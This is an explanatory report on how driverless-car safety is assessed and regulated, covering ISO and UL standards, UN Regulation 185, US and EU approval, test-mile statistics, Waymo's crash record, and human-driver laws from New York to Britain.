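Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily a person could prevent that harm. If a driverless car could enter a junction on red because its camera image froze, that hazard would probably get the worst rating on all three, which would put it in the strictest of four classes. For that class, the standard suggests a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. A frozen image is fairly easy to detect, because the camera can number its images and the computer can stop the car when the numbers stop rising.

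The hardware target doesn't apply to glare, because glare doesn't cause hardware to fail. ISO 21448 treats glare as a "triggering condition", a circumstance that can set off dangerous behaviour in a system with no fault. Developers list such conditions, test how the system responds, and improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They might fit a camera with a higher dynamic range or keep cars off west-facing streets at sunset. They must also search for dangerous conditions they have not yet thought of, which is much harder. The standard leaves developers to decide what level of risk is acceptable and how much testing is needed to show that the system meets it.

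The European Commission's 2022 regulation makes the same distinction, using "functional safety" for hazards caused by malfunctions and "operational safety" for those that arise without one. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service.

ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification, adapts these ideas to trained networks. This kind of ISO document is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard. Developers have to set safety requirements for the network, show that their data suits those requirements, and keep checking the network after release. For low sun, they would need images from the production camera with the sun near each type of signal, and a record of any combination they lack.

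UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, covers the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and a developer must deal with each one or justify leaving it out. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements after deployment that show whether the argument's assumptions were wrong. It does not set a number of test miles or a pass mark for driving.

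All four documents are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them binding. Many companies already follow some of them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the US market, wants regulators to accept compliance with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 where new rules overlap with those standards.

None of the four sets a numerical weather threshold, such as a minimum visibility in fog or a minimum detection rate in rain. A single limit would be too strict for some vehicles or too lax for others, because visibility of 50 metres may be ample for a shuttle at 20 km/h and far too little for a lorry at 90 km/h.

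A threshold could instead depend on the vehicle's speed. In fog of measured visibility, the car might have to read a standard traffic light from its stopping distance, which was 39 metres at 50 km/h in the earlier example. The idea would be popular. In a 2024 survey by the non-profit Consumer Reports (2026), 59 per cent of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for self-driving vehicles, and another 20 per cent somewhat supported one. Human drivers do not face such a demanding test. In Britain, learners have to read a number plate from 20 metres in good daylight, but they do not have to repeat the test in fog.

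### The United Nations rules: adopted, but not yet in force

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement by which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States.

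Regulation No. 185 is still a draft in treaty law. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force the same day, about 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier estimate of roughly one month. A country can also accept the regulation but give notice that it won't start applying it on that date.

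The global technical regulation does not bind carmakers directly. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each member country has to implement it through its own rulemaking. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

The two texts are largely the same, and both require four things of a manufacturer. First, it must run a safety management system throughout the life of the driving system. This is the set of procedures by which a company finds hazards, assigns someone to deal with them and checks the result. Second, it must write a safety case for the particular driving system. Third, it must test the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and show that its simulator is credible. Fourth, once the cars are in use, it must monitor them, report serious events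 and record safety data on board.

The working group's Japanese co-chair told the forum's March session that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). So there is no standard fog test that a car must pass. An authority may run its own confirmatory tests, but the draft that NHTSA published for comment made these optional and did not define the scenes precisely.

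Reporting may also miss some useful warnings. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation describes two conditions in the draft that trigger a report, an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. A car that ran a red light in glare and hit nothing would meet neither condition, although the maker might include the event in a periodic report on trends.

### Who is the "competent and careful" driver?

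The carmakers' alliance and Consumer Reports disagree about much else, but both point out that nobody has defined how to measure whether a system is as safe as the "competent and careful" human driver in the rules.

Whether a car passes could depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose the average driver runs a red light in low sun once in 20,000 approaches, but attentive drivers who slow down and lower the visor do so once in 200,000. A car that runs the light once in 50,000 approaches does so less often than the average driver but four times as often as the attentive ones.

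Proposed guidance would leave the choice largely to the maker. The maker would have to explain how it determines and applies the concept, but the guidance would not favor any one approach, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Alliance would prefer to rely for now on the general principle that a system must be free of unreasonable risk. That principle seems no easier to measure, and relying on it would drop the one comparison that most people understand.

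The Alliance also objects to the draft's requirement that an automated driving system's behaviour "shall not cause collisions". It argues that no system can meet an absolute rule, partly because something may obscure the sensors. This is fair for a stone that hits the lens without warning, but less convincing for low sun, because a car can predict it from the time and its direction of travel, and slow down.

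Countries are still working out how to apply the rules. A workshop on implementing them first met on 15 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In a document for another meeting that month, Britain pointed out that some requirements in No. 185 have no instructions for assessing them. Japan proposed studying whether driving systems built from a single network need special requirements, because investigators may be unable to trace why such a network made a mistake. The FIA, a motoring federation, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but regards them as a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology.

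### American self-certification and European approval

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the regulator acts mostly after the cars are on the road. In the European Union, an authority must approve an automated driving system before it goes on the road.

| | United States (federal) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | The maker certifies its own vehicle | An authority assesses and approves the driving system |
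| Test of driving ability | No federal standard | Performance requirements, traffic scenarios and the maker's safety documents |
| Numbers allowed | No limit for cars that meet the standards | 1,500 registrations per type a year, with valet parking the first exception |
| After deployment | Crash reports to NHTSA, investigations and recalls | The maker reports to the approval authority |

US federal standards cover matters such as brakes and lights, but none requires an automated driving system to recognise a red light. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes NHTSA as saying in January 2025 that the data and methods needed for such standards "do not yet exist". NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and driverless deployment, and plans to take comments until 31 July 2027.

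NHTSA has proposed to exempt automated vehicles without manual controls from its rules on windscreen defogging and wipers. Consumer Reports accepts the rationale in *CR comments to NHTSA on the notice of proposed rulemaking*, since the rules were written for human drivers. But a camera behind the windscreen also needs clear glass, and no federal standard specifies how clear its view must be.

Most federal evidence therefore comes from vehicles already on the road. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 systems, and NHTSA sought approval in 2026 to extend this requirement for three years with simpler reports. When a pattern emerges, the agency can investigate and seek a recall, as it may do with Tesla. Consumer Reports wants companies to report the miles driven with the system engaged as well. To judge performance in fog, the agency would also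 need to know how many of those miles were driven in fog.

The organisation also warns that safety cases could become self-attestation if NHTSA adopted them without independent checks. The Alliance replies that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical capacity to approve safety cases in advance, and that delays would hold back life-saving technology. The Alliance would let reviewers work for the manufacturer if they are organisationally separate. Such reviewers would know the system well, but the cost of a delay to their employer could influence their judgement.

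European approval requires much more before the first ride. The manufacturer must describe its chosen test scenarios, the operational design domain, and how the system responds when conditions exceed that domain. The regulation lists lower speeds as one possible response to bad weather but gives no visibility at which a car must slow down. A superseded draft from the European Commission (2021) included a minimum range of vision in fog and a maximum rainfall among the operating conditions to be described, but the figures would have depended on the vehicle.

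The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made automated valet parking the first use exempt from the limit of 1,500 vehicles. The regulation caps speed at 30 km/h, lists test scenes in some detail, and leaves the pass/fail criteria to the authority. Parking is an easier case because a slow car can stop within a few metres and a car park has few traffic lights.

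Europe is weaker at learning from crashes. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the safety group ETSC complains that the EU, unlike the United States, has no central agency to monitor them. Approval and crash monitoring catch different problems, so a country would benefit from both. An assessor may notice that nobody tested the system on a signal with the sun behind it, but a rare error that nobody imagined will probably show up only in large-scale driving.

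China is also making its national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems compulsory, from 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types and a year later for all types, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### A short safety case for red lights in low sun

Suppose a company runs 500 driverless cars in one city and wants to show that they obey red lights in low sun. Each car passes 100 traffic lights a day, 40 per cent of them red, and the sun is close to the signal at 1 per cent of the red ones. The fleet therefore meets 200 red lights a day in low sun.

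| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In low sun, a car enters a junction on red in fewer than 1 in 100,000 approaches to a red light |
| Operating limit | Up to 50 km/h, at mapped junctions where at least one of two signals is more than 5 degrees from the sun |
| Main hazard | The network reads red as green and the car meets crossing traffic |
| Protection | The car treats an unreadable light as red, and checks a green against the other signal and the traffic |
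| Evidence | 30,000 recorded approaches without a false green, staged tests of the cross-check, closed-loop simulation, and braking tests |
| Remaining risk | A false green that the cross-check fails to catch |
| Monitoring | The company reviews every disagreement between signals and closes a junction to its cars after any false green |

Williams sorts the causes of perception failure into the sensing vehicle, the environment and the object being detected, which makes a useful checklist of hazards. Examples could be, respectively, a dirty windscreen, the sun and a faded lamp. The company should test these causes together as well as separately, because dirt on the glass worsens the haze around the sun.

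The number in the claim comes from two pieces of evidence. With no false greens in 30,000 approaches, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 10,000, provided the approaches are independent. In staged tests, the cross-check caught nine false greens out of ten. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

At 200 relevant red lights a day, that would allow about one violation every 500 days. Many violations would cause no crash, because the crossing road may be empty. (A careful company would also allow for the uncertainty in the nine out of ten.)

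The weakest step is the assumption that 30,000 approaches are 30,000 independent tests. Suppose they all took place at 50 junctions, 600 at each. The lamp, street and sun at a junction look much the same every evening, so a network that reads the signal correctly once will probably do so again the next day. The tests therefore tell the company little about other junctions. Even if the network made no errors at those 50, it could still fail at up to about 6 per cent of the city's junctions. In a city with 1,000 junctions, that is up to about 60 where the cars might run a red light whenever the sun is low.

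The company can collect data at more junctions, but it would need to test about 3,000 without a failure to show that fewer than one in 1,000 causes failures. Limiting the service to junctions it has tested might be more practical. Even then, it has to repeat the tests as the seasons change, because the sun sets behind a different part of the street in June than in December.

The cross-check has a similar problem because both signals reach the same network through the same hazy windscreen, so whatever causes one false green can cause another. If the check catches only half the false greens in real glare, the risk rises to 1 in 20,000, five times the claimed limit. Checking that the crossing traffic has stopped gives more independent evidence, but only when there is some.

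Someone also has to establish the true colour of the traffic light in each recording. If the people labelling the images can't tell the colour, they may discard the approaches that matter most. The company could avoid this by getting the city's records of when each signal changed.

### Why test miles alone cannot settle it

If a car fails at an average rate of $p$ per mile, and failures are independent, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is

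$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below $p$, the tester needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

$$e^{-pn} = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To support a claimed rate of one failure in 100 million miles, a fleet must drive 300 million miles with no failures. If the rate applies to a condition that makes up 1 per cent of driving, the fleet needs 30 billion miles in total to collect 300 million in that condition.

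| Rate to rule out | Miles in the condition, no failures | Fleet miles if the condition fills 1% of driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 30 billion |

One in 100 million is close to the US rate of road deaths per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation with a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

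A large commercial fleet could do that sooner. If 3,000 cars each drive 50,000 miles a year, they cover 300 million miles in two years, but 30 billion miles would take them 200 years. The company could shorten this by deliberately driving more in low sun, for instance by sending cars east at sunrise. If a fifth of its miles were in low sun, it would need 1.5 billion miles in total, which would still take ten years.

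Each failure during testing increases the number of miles required. The tester needs about 4.7/p miles with one failure and about 6.3/p with two, so a requirement of 300 million miles rises to 474 million and then 630 million. A failure doesn't by itself mean that the car is unsafe, since even a car that meets the safety target will occasionally fail.

The formula also assumes that the car stays the same. Over two years, a company will update its software many times, and an update that improves detection in fog could worsen detection in glare. Restarting the mile count after each update would make proof impossible, but keeping all the old miles would overstate the evidence for the new version. A sensible compromise is to count the old miles only if tests show that the new version does at least as well in the conditions that matter.

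Road testing is still necessary because it can reveal common failures fairly quickly. A car that fails once in 10,000 miles will probably do so within the first month of a modest trial. Road testing is inefficient only for failures so rare that even a dangerous car might not have one during the trial.

### Testing the rare scenes directly

A tester can avoid most of the ordinary miles by dividing driving into types of scene and testing each type separately. If $f_s$ is the share of approaches that belong to scene type $s$, and $q_s$ is the chance of failure in that type, the overall failure rate per approach is

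$$r = \sum_s f_s\,q_s$$

Here is a hypothetical example for traffic lights:

| Scene | Share of approaches | Chance of failure | Failures per million approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 98.9% | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| Fog | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Sun behind the signal | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 |

More than four fifths of the risk comes from a scene that occurs in one approach in a thousand. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in that scene, a tester needs 3,000 staged approaches without a failure. In ordinary driving, the car would have to make 3 million approaches to encounter the scene 3,000 times.

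Simulation can produce the staged approaches overnight, varying the height of the sun, the colour of the housing and the dirt on the glass. This works only if simulated glare affects the camera and the network as real glare does. If the simulator leaves out haze inside the lens, for example, the real failure rate could be ten times the simulated one, and a million more runs would not correct the error. The tester can check the simulator by recreating real approaches, including some where the network failed, and comparing the network's simulated outputs with its real ones.

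The UN rules require makers to demonstrate that their simulators are credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation thinks the draft goes too far, since parts of it include questions about the qualifications of the people who run the simulation. Its stronger objection is that the draft gives no benchmark for sufficient validation. A maker could run a million or a billion scenes without knowing whether that would satisfy an authority.

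The calculation also needs the correct share for each scene. If the sun is behind the signal in 0.3 per cent of approaches instead of 0.1, the total rises from 1.2 to 3.2 failures per million. The shares vary by city because, around the equinoxes, the sun is behind the signal more often on a grid of streets that run exactly east to west than in a town with winding roads.

Track tests avoid many simulation errors but cover few scenes, and any list of test scenes will omit dangers that nobody has thought of.

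Engineers can use the Good-Turing estimate to judge how much the list is missing. It puts the chance that the next observation is of a new kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Suppose they drive for 10,000 hours, note the main cause of trouble in each hour, and find 40 causes that occurred only once. The chance of a new cause in the next hour is then about 0.4 per cent, or one every 250 hours, which means the list is far from complete. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so the company would have to start again when it moves from Phoenix to Seattle.

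### What near misses can add

Near misses happen more often than crashes, so they can reveal a problem sooner. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented research in October 2026 on whether measures such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision could distinguish crashes from normal driving. The researchers tested this using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 study of American drivers.

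The distance measure had an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision had 0.832. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the measure separates crashes from normal driving perfectly. If you picked one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, the distance measure would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time.

Those are good scores, but they come from human drivers. To predict a driverless car's crash rate from its near misses, a company has to assume that near misses lead to crashes about as often as they do for people. The true rate could be lower, because a computer may brake faster than a person and turn more near misses into harmless events. It could also be higher, because the car may drive into danger without braking if its network confidently misreads a red light as green.

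Distance to the vehicle ahead is also a poor measure for red lights, where the danger comes from the side. A better measure is the time between the car leaving a spot in the junction and another vehicle reaching it. The company could also count every false green, including those the cross-check caught. If it expects one false green in 10,000 approaches and finds five in the first 10,000, it has a warning before anyone is hurt.

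### Waymo's crash record, and the missing weather

Waymo has released the most detailed comparison of a driverless service with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. It covers driving without a person at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin until January 2025.

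Waymo had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, though such crashes are rare, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 39 to 99 per cent. It had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, the type that a misread red light would cause, fell by 96 per cent. The researchers work for Waymo, but the difference is so large that their choice of method is unlikely to explain all of it.

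This is strong evidence that the whole vehicle is safer than human drivers on those streets in the usual mix of conditions. Because the vehicle also uses radar, lidar and maps, the evidence can't show that a car with cameras alone would do as well.

The study separates crashes by type and severity but not by weather or sun position. Three of the four cities are fairly dry and snow is rare in all of them, so the data probably include little heavy rain outside Austin and hardly any snow. Low sun is common in all four cities. If it severely impaired the vehicles' perception, there would probably have been more crashes at junctions, but the average could hide a moderate impairment.

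Separate figures for low sun would have been of limited use over 56.7 million miles. If 1 per cent of those miles were driven in low sun, that would be 567,000 miles. At an assumed rate of four injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average about 2.3 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about one time in ten, so even a record of no injury crashes in low sun would not have been convincing.

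Waymo's published comparison had grown to 127 million miles by September 2025. If 1 per cent of those miles were driven in low sun, that would be 1.27 million miles. Human drivers would average about five injury crashes over that distance, with a less than 1 per cent chance of having none. If Waymo published its miles and crashes by weather and sun position, an outsider could now begin to judge how it performs in low sun, at least for injuries. The comparison would also need the human crash rate in low sun, which is probably higher than average. The low-sun mileage is still hundreds of times too small to judge deaths.

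## Laws that require a human driver

Waymo can't sell driverless rides in New York because state law requires a human driver. A human-driver requirement is a legal rule that a person must be in the vehicle or at its controls. A car can't meet this requirement without that person, even if its recognition network has a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.99 or the whole car is proven safer than human drivers.

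The rule can also allow a car with poor perception. A Level 2 car has a human driver by definition, so it meets the requirement even if its software fails to detect that glare has blinded the cameras.

### The forms of the requirement

Some of these rules are deliberate responses to automation. Others are much older, and their authors simply took a driver for granted.

| Form | What it requires | Example |
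|---|---|---|
| Traffic code | A human driver for every vehicle | New York State |
| Rule on hands or seats | A hand on the wheel, or a person in the driver's seat | New York State; the Minneapolis proposal |
| Test permit | A qualified person ready to take over | New York City |
| Taxi or minicab licence | A licensed driver on every paid trip | London |
| Vehicle standard | Controls that a person can operate | The US brake standard for cars |
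| Roadside duty | Someone to do a job outside the vehicle | The US rule on warning devices for stopped trucks |
| Treaty | National laws under which every vehicle has a driver | The Vienna Convention |

A company may have to satisfy several of these laws at once. In New York, the city's taxi licensing rules would still apply if the traffic code were amended. A country can also allow tests on public roads but still require a driver. Poland has allowed such tests since 24 June 2026, but a person with a driving licence must be present, according to GeekWeek's *Zmiana przepisów. Co się dzieje, gdy samochody autonomiczne łamią prawo?* (2026).

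Old traffic codes can be hard to interpret. If a code requires "the driver" to stop at a red light, a court might decide that a company can be the driver, or that a car without a human driver is illegal.

Vehicle standards can assume a human driver without mentioning one. The US brake standard for cars, for example, has long required a foot control for the main brakes, so the maker of a car without pedals needs a change in the standard, an exemption, or some other way to comply. According to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026), a draft federal bill would stop regulators from requiring manual controls in automated vehicles that carry only goods.

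Federal rules on warning devices indirectly require a human driver. They require warning signs on the road around a broken-down truck, and a driverless truck has nobody to put them there. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) explains that this effectively bans driverless trucks. In 2023 Waymo and the trucking company Aurora asked for permission to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, and submitted studies in which drivers reacted similarly to the beacons and the signs. The regulator refused. Aurora obtained a limited waiver in a court settlement in October 2025, but it needs renewal every three months and covers no other company.

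### The Vienna Convention and its amendment

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic is a 1968 treaty that makes traffic rules similar enough for people to drive abroad. Article 8 requires that "every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver" and that the driver be able to control the vehicle at all times. The treaty binds governments, which must bring their traffic laws into line with it.

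A first amendment, in force since 2016, allows driver-assistance systems that meet UN vehicle regulations or that the driver can override or switch off. The car must still have a driver.

The second amendment, Article 34 bis, took effect in July 2022 and deals with cars that have no driver. It treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with two sets of rules. The first covers the vehicle's technology and includes any international instruments that apply. The new UN regulation on automated driving could become one of them. The second is the country's own law on operating such vehicles.

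Article 34 bis removes an obstacle to driverless cars but doesn't authorise their use. A country that has no law on operating them can't rely on the article until its parliament passes one. The article's effect is also limited to the country whose law applies, so one country's approval of a driverless taxi does not oblige its neighbour to admit the car.

The United States never joined the Vienna Convention, but it is party to the older 1949 Geneva Convention, which also requires every vehicle to have a driver. Driverless taxis still run in several American states, so the obstacles there come from state and city law.

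### New York: eight test cars and a withdrawn proposal

New York's traffic law requires a human driver behind the wheel, according to WSKG's *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* (2026). Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a stricter requirement that a licensed driver keep at least one hand on the steering wheel.

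In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply for permits to run driverless services in New York State outside New York City. She withdrew the proposal in February because, her spokesperson said, it lacked support, including in the legislature. A poll that month had found self-driving cars deeply unpopular in the state. The unions that opposed the plan were worried mainly about drivers' jobs, a concern that tests of a car's cameras could not address.

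A city permit still let Waymo test up to eight cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn until the end of March, with a trained specialist behind the wheel, according to Fox News' *New York halts robotaxi expansion plan*. The permit didn't allow paid rides. A commercial launch would need licences from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission and a change in state law.

Tesla had to adapt its Cybercab for New York. The version that carries passengers in Texas and Florida has no steering wheel, but *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that the ones seen in New York in summer 2026 had a wheel and a person behind it. The city's transportation department said Tesla was testing a "supervised" system.

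### What a company can learn with a driver on board

A test permit that requires a human driver hardly limits what a company can learn on a given trip about how well the car recognizes traffic lights. The cameras record the same glare whether or not someone is in the driver's seat, and engineers can later compare each reading with the light's actual state.

Fleet size is a bigger problem. The 500 cars in the earlier safety-case example together met 200 red lights a day in low sun, so they could collect the 30,000 recorded approaches in 150 days. Eight cars would meet about three such lights a day and need 26 years.

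A human driver also interrupts the test. If the car fails to slow for a red light, the driver brakes, and engineers have to recreate the scene in a simulator to find out whether the software would have recovered in time.

Some questions can be answered only by running cars without a driver inside. A company with a driver in every car can practice reaching a minimal risk condition, such as by pulling over in fog, but it can't find out how well its remote staff cope when a frightened passenger is alone in a stopped car, or how the police move that car out of the way.

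### Massachusetts: a provision that disappeared

An early version of the Mass Wins Act, an economic development bill in Massachusetts, would in effect have allowed companies such as Waymo to run driverless services. The governor's office dropped the provision in spring 2026, after the state's economic development secretary met labour leaders from groups including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. Wilkins (2026) recounts this in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, drawing on a Boston Globe report of 30 November.

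Waymo says Massachusetts must legalise fully autonomous vehicles before the company can offer rides in them in Boston, according to CBS News' *Waymo wants Massachusetts to legalize driverless cars*. The company had already driven there with people at the wheel. Companies must apply to the state's transport department before testing automated driving on public roads, and the department said Waymo had not applied.

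Waymo also cited its testing in some of the country's snowiest cities. That testing is relevant to whether the service would be safe in a Boston winter, but Waymo would still need a law allowing it to operate without a human driver.

Maryland's lawmakers also ended their 2026 session without authorising driverless vehicles, according to CBS News' *Maryland lawmakers don't authorize driverless vehicles before legislative session ends*. Waymo had testified for two bills there and begun manual test drives in December 2025. A company that wants to remove a human-driver requirement has to get a new law through the whole legislature, while the requirement's supporters can keep it by preventing a vote or winning one.

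### Minneapolis: passed, vetoed, not revived

The Minneapolis City Council tried to require a city licence for driverless ride services and a human "safety monitor" in every car. Under its ordinance, called Workers Drive Minneapolis, the monitor would have needed a driver's licence and immediate access to steering, braking and acceleration, which in practice means sitting in the driver's seat. Companies would have had to pay the monitor at least the minimum wage. FOX 9's *Waymo in Minneapolis* describes the minimum pay as the rates the city already sets for ride-hailing drivers.

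| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October | The council passes the ordinance by 7 votes to 6 |
| 2 October | Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes it |
| 15 October | The council votes 7 to 5 to override the veto, two votes short of the nine it needs |

The ordinance therefore never became law. It would have taken effect in October 2027, according to Mass Transit's *There’s one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors*, and would have made Minneapolis the first American city with such a rule for robotaxis.

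Council member Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the Minneapolis driverless vehicle ordinance, said it was not a ban and would keep driverless companies and ride-hailing drivers "on a level playing field". CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reports that Mayor Frey, who vetoed it, called it a back-door ban and Waymo called it a "de facto ban". Before the override vote, Wonsley said she would bring another resolution on drivers' jobs if the override failed, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*. Neighbouring St. Paul chose to study driverless vehicles before writing any rules.

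The veto did not make driverless taxis legal in Minneapolis. A bill to allow them failed in the Minnesota legislature earlier in the year, and Brad Tabke, who co-chairs the state House's transport committee, says current state law doesn't permit them, according to CBS News' *Waymo's future in Twin Cities uncertain* (2026). Tabke's opinion isn't a court ruling, but a company would take a risk by ignoring it. Waymo has kept testing in the area with drivers behind the wheel. If the state does legalise driverless services, no city monitor rule will block them, because the ordinance failed.

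### Why a paid monitor removes the saving

The monitor's wage explains why both sides expected such a large effect. Suppose a ride-hailing driver, a monitor and a remote worker each cost 20 dollars an hour, and a car completes two paid trips an hour. An ordinary car costs 8 dollars an hour to run, and a robotaxi costs 14 because of its sensors and computer. In both kinds of robotaxi service, one remote worker helps ten cars.

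| Service | Person in the car | Remote help | Vehicle | Cost per hour | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ride-hailing | $20 | – | $8 | $28 | $14 |
| Driverless taxi | – | $2 | $14 | $16 | $8 |
| Robotaxi with a monitor | $20 | $2 | $14 | $36 | $18 |

A robotaxi costs $6 less per trip than an ordinary car if it has no human monitor. Adding a monitor makes it $4 more expensive than the ordinary car, because the company then pays for both the machine and the person it was meant to replace.

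These figures are invented, and a real robotaxi may cost much more to run. FOX 9 notes that a Waymo ride already tends to cost more than a comparable Uber or Lyft trip in cities that don't require a human monitor in the car. The higher price may reflect passengers' willingness to pay extra for a private ride rather than higher running costs, but it suggests that Waymo could not easily pass a monitor's wage on to them.

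Better software doesn't reduce this cost. If the cars need help half as often, one remote worker can support twice as many, but every car still needs its own monitor. At this wage, monitoring a robotaxi that is on the road for 20 hours a day would cost $146,000 a year, even if the monitor never touched the controls.

A company might still accept the expense of a human driver for a while, to test the service or get passengers used to it, but that expense is much harder to justify in a permanent business.

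### California: the company answers for the car

California allows vehicles to operate without a human driver and holds a company responsible instead. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment. The Public Utilities Commission authorises passenger services.

Until July 2026 the police could not cite a car with nobody in it. In September 2025 an officer in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and found no driver to ticket, according to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026). The police department had to inform Waymo and rely on the company to correct the software.

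Since 1 July, manufacturers have received a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when one of their cars breaks a traffic rule, for example by running a red light. The company must report the details to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 in more serious cases. It must also answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds and clear its cars from an emergency area within two minutes of being ordered to.

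The notices carry no set penalty (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). Safety researcher Phil Koopman told Speedway Media that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but that a record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns. A separate rule penalises companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

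The DMV's strongest sanction is its control over the permit. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo from California's freeways and called the company's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" there, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026). Three Waymo cars had entered a construction zone on Route 101, and another had tried to pass a rolling police blockade. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

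California was therefore able to stop driverless cars on the roads where they had caused trouble and let the service continue on city streets. It did this even though Waymo reports that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over 220 million miles than an average human driver would have had over the same distance.

One of the failures that shaped the July rules happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic signals had gone dark. Treating the unreadable lights as red protected the cars from crossing traffic, but they blocked the road while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do, which caused congestion across the city.

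### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out who takes the driver's place. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally in stated places and circumstances. An authorisation could therefore cover driving on city streets in clear weather but not in fog.

Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if no individual controls it and nobody monitors it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car with the safety monitor that Minneapolis wanted would not meet this definition, because the monitor's job is to watch the road and be ready to step in.

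Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for ensuring that the vehicle can still pass the test. The Act distinguishes two ways of using the vehicle.

| | User in charge | No user in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the car | Someone in position to take control | Passengers only, or nobody |
| If the car runs a red light by itself | That person commits no driving offence | There is no driver to prosecute |
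| If the system can't continue | It asks the person to take over and allows time to do so | A licensed operator must detect the problem and respond |
| Closest SAE level | 3 | 4 |

The user in charge still counts as the driver for other purposes, so being drunk in that seat can be an offence. They lose their protection for how the car drives if they ignore a request to take over until the time allowed runs out.

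The government may change, suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation after a single traffic violation, meaning anything that would be an offence if a human were driving. An officer assessing the violation assumes that nothing can be proved about the hypothetical human driver's state of mind, so the company can't argue that it was an honest mistake because the car's network classified a red light as green.

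The Act keeps a human-driver requirement for everyone outside this scheme. Section 53 makes it an offence to use a vehicle with nobody in position to control it, unless an authorised driverless feature is engaged and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

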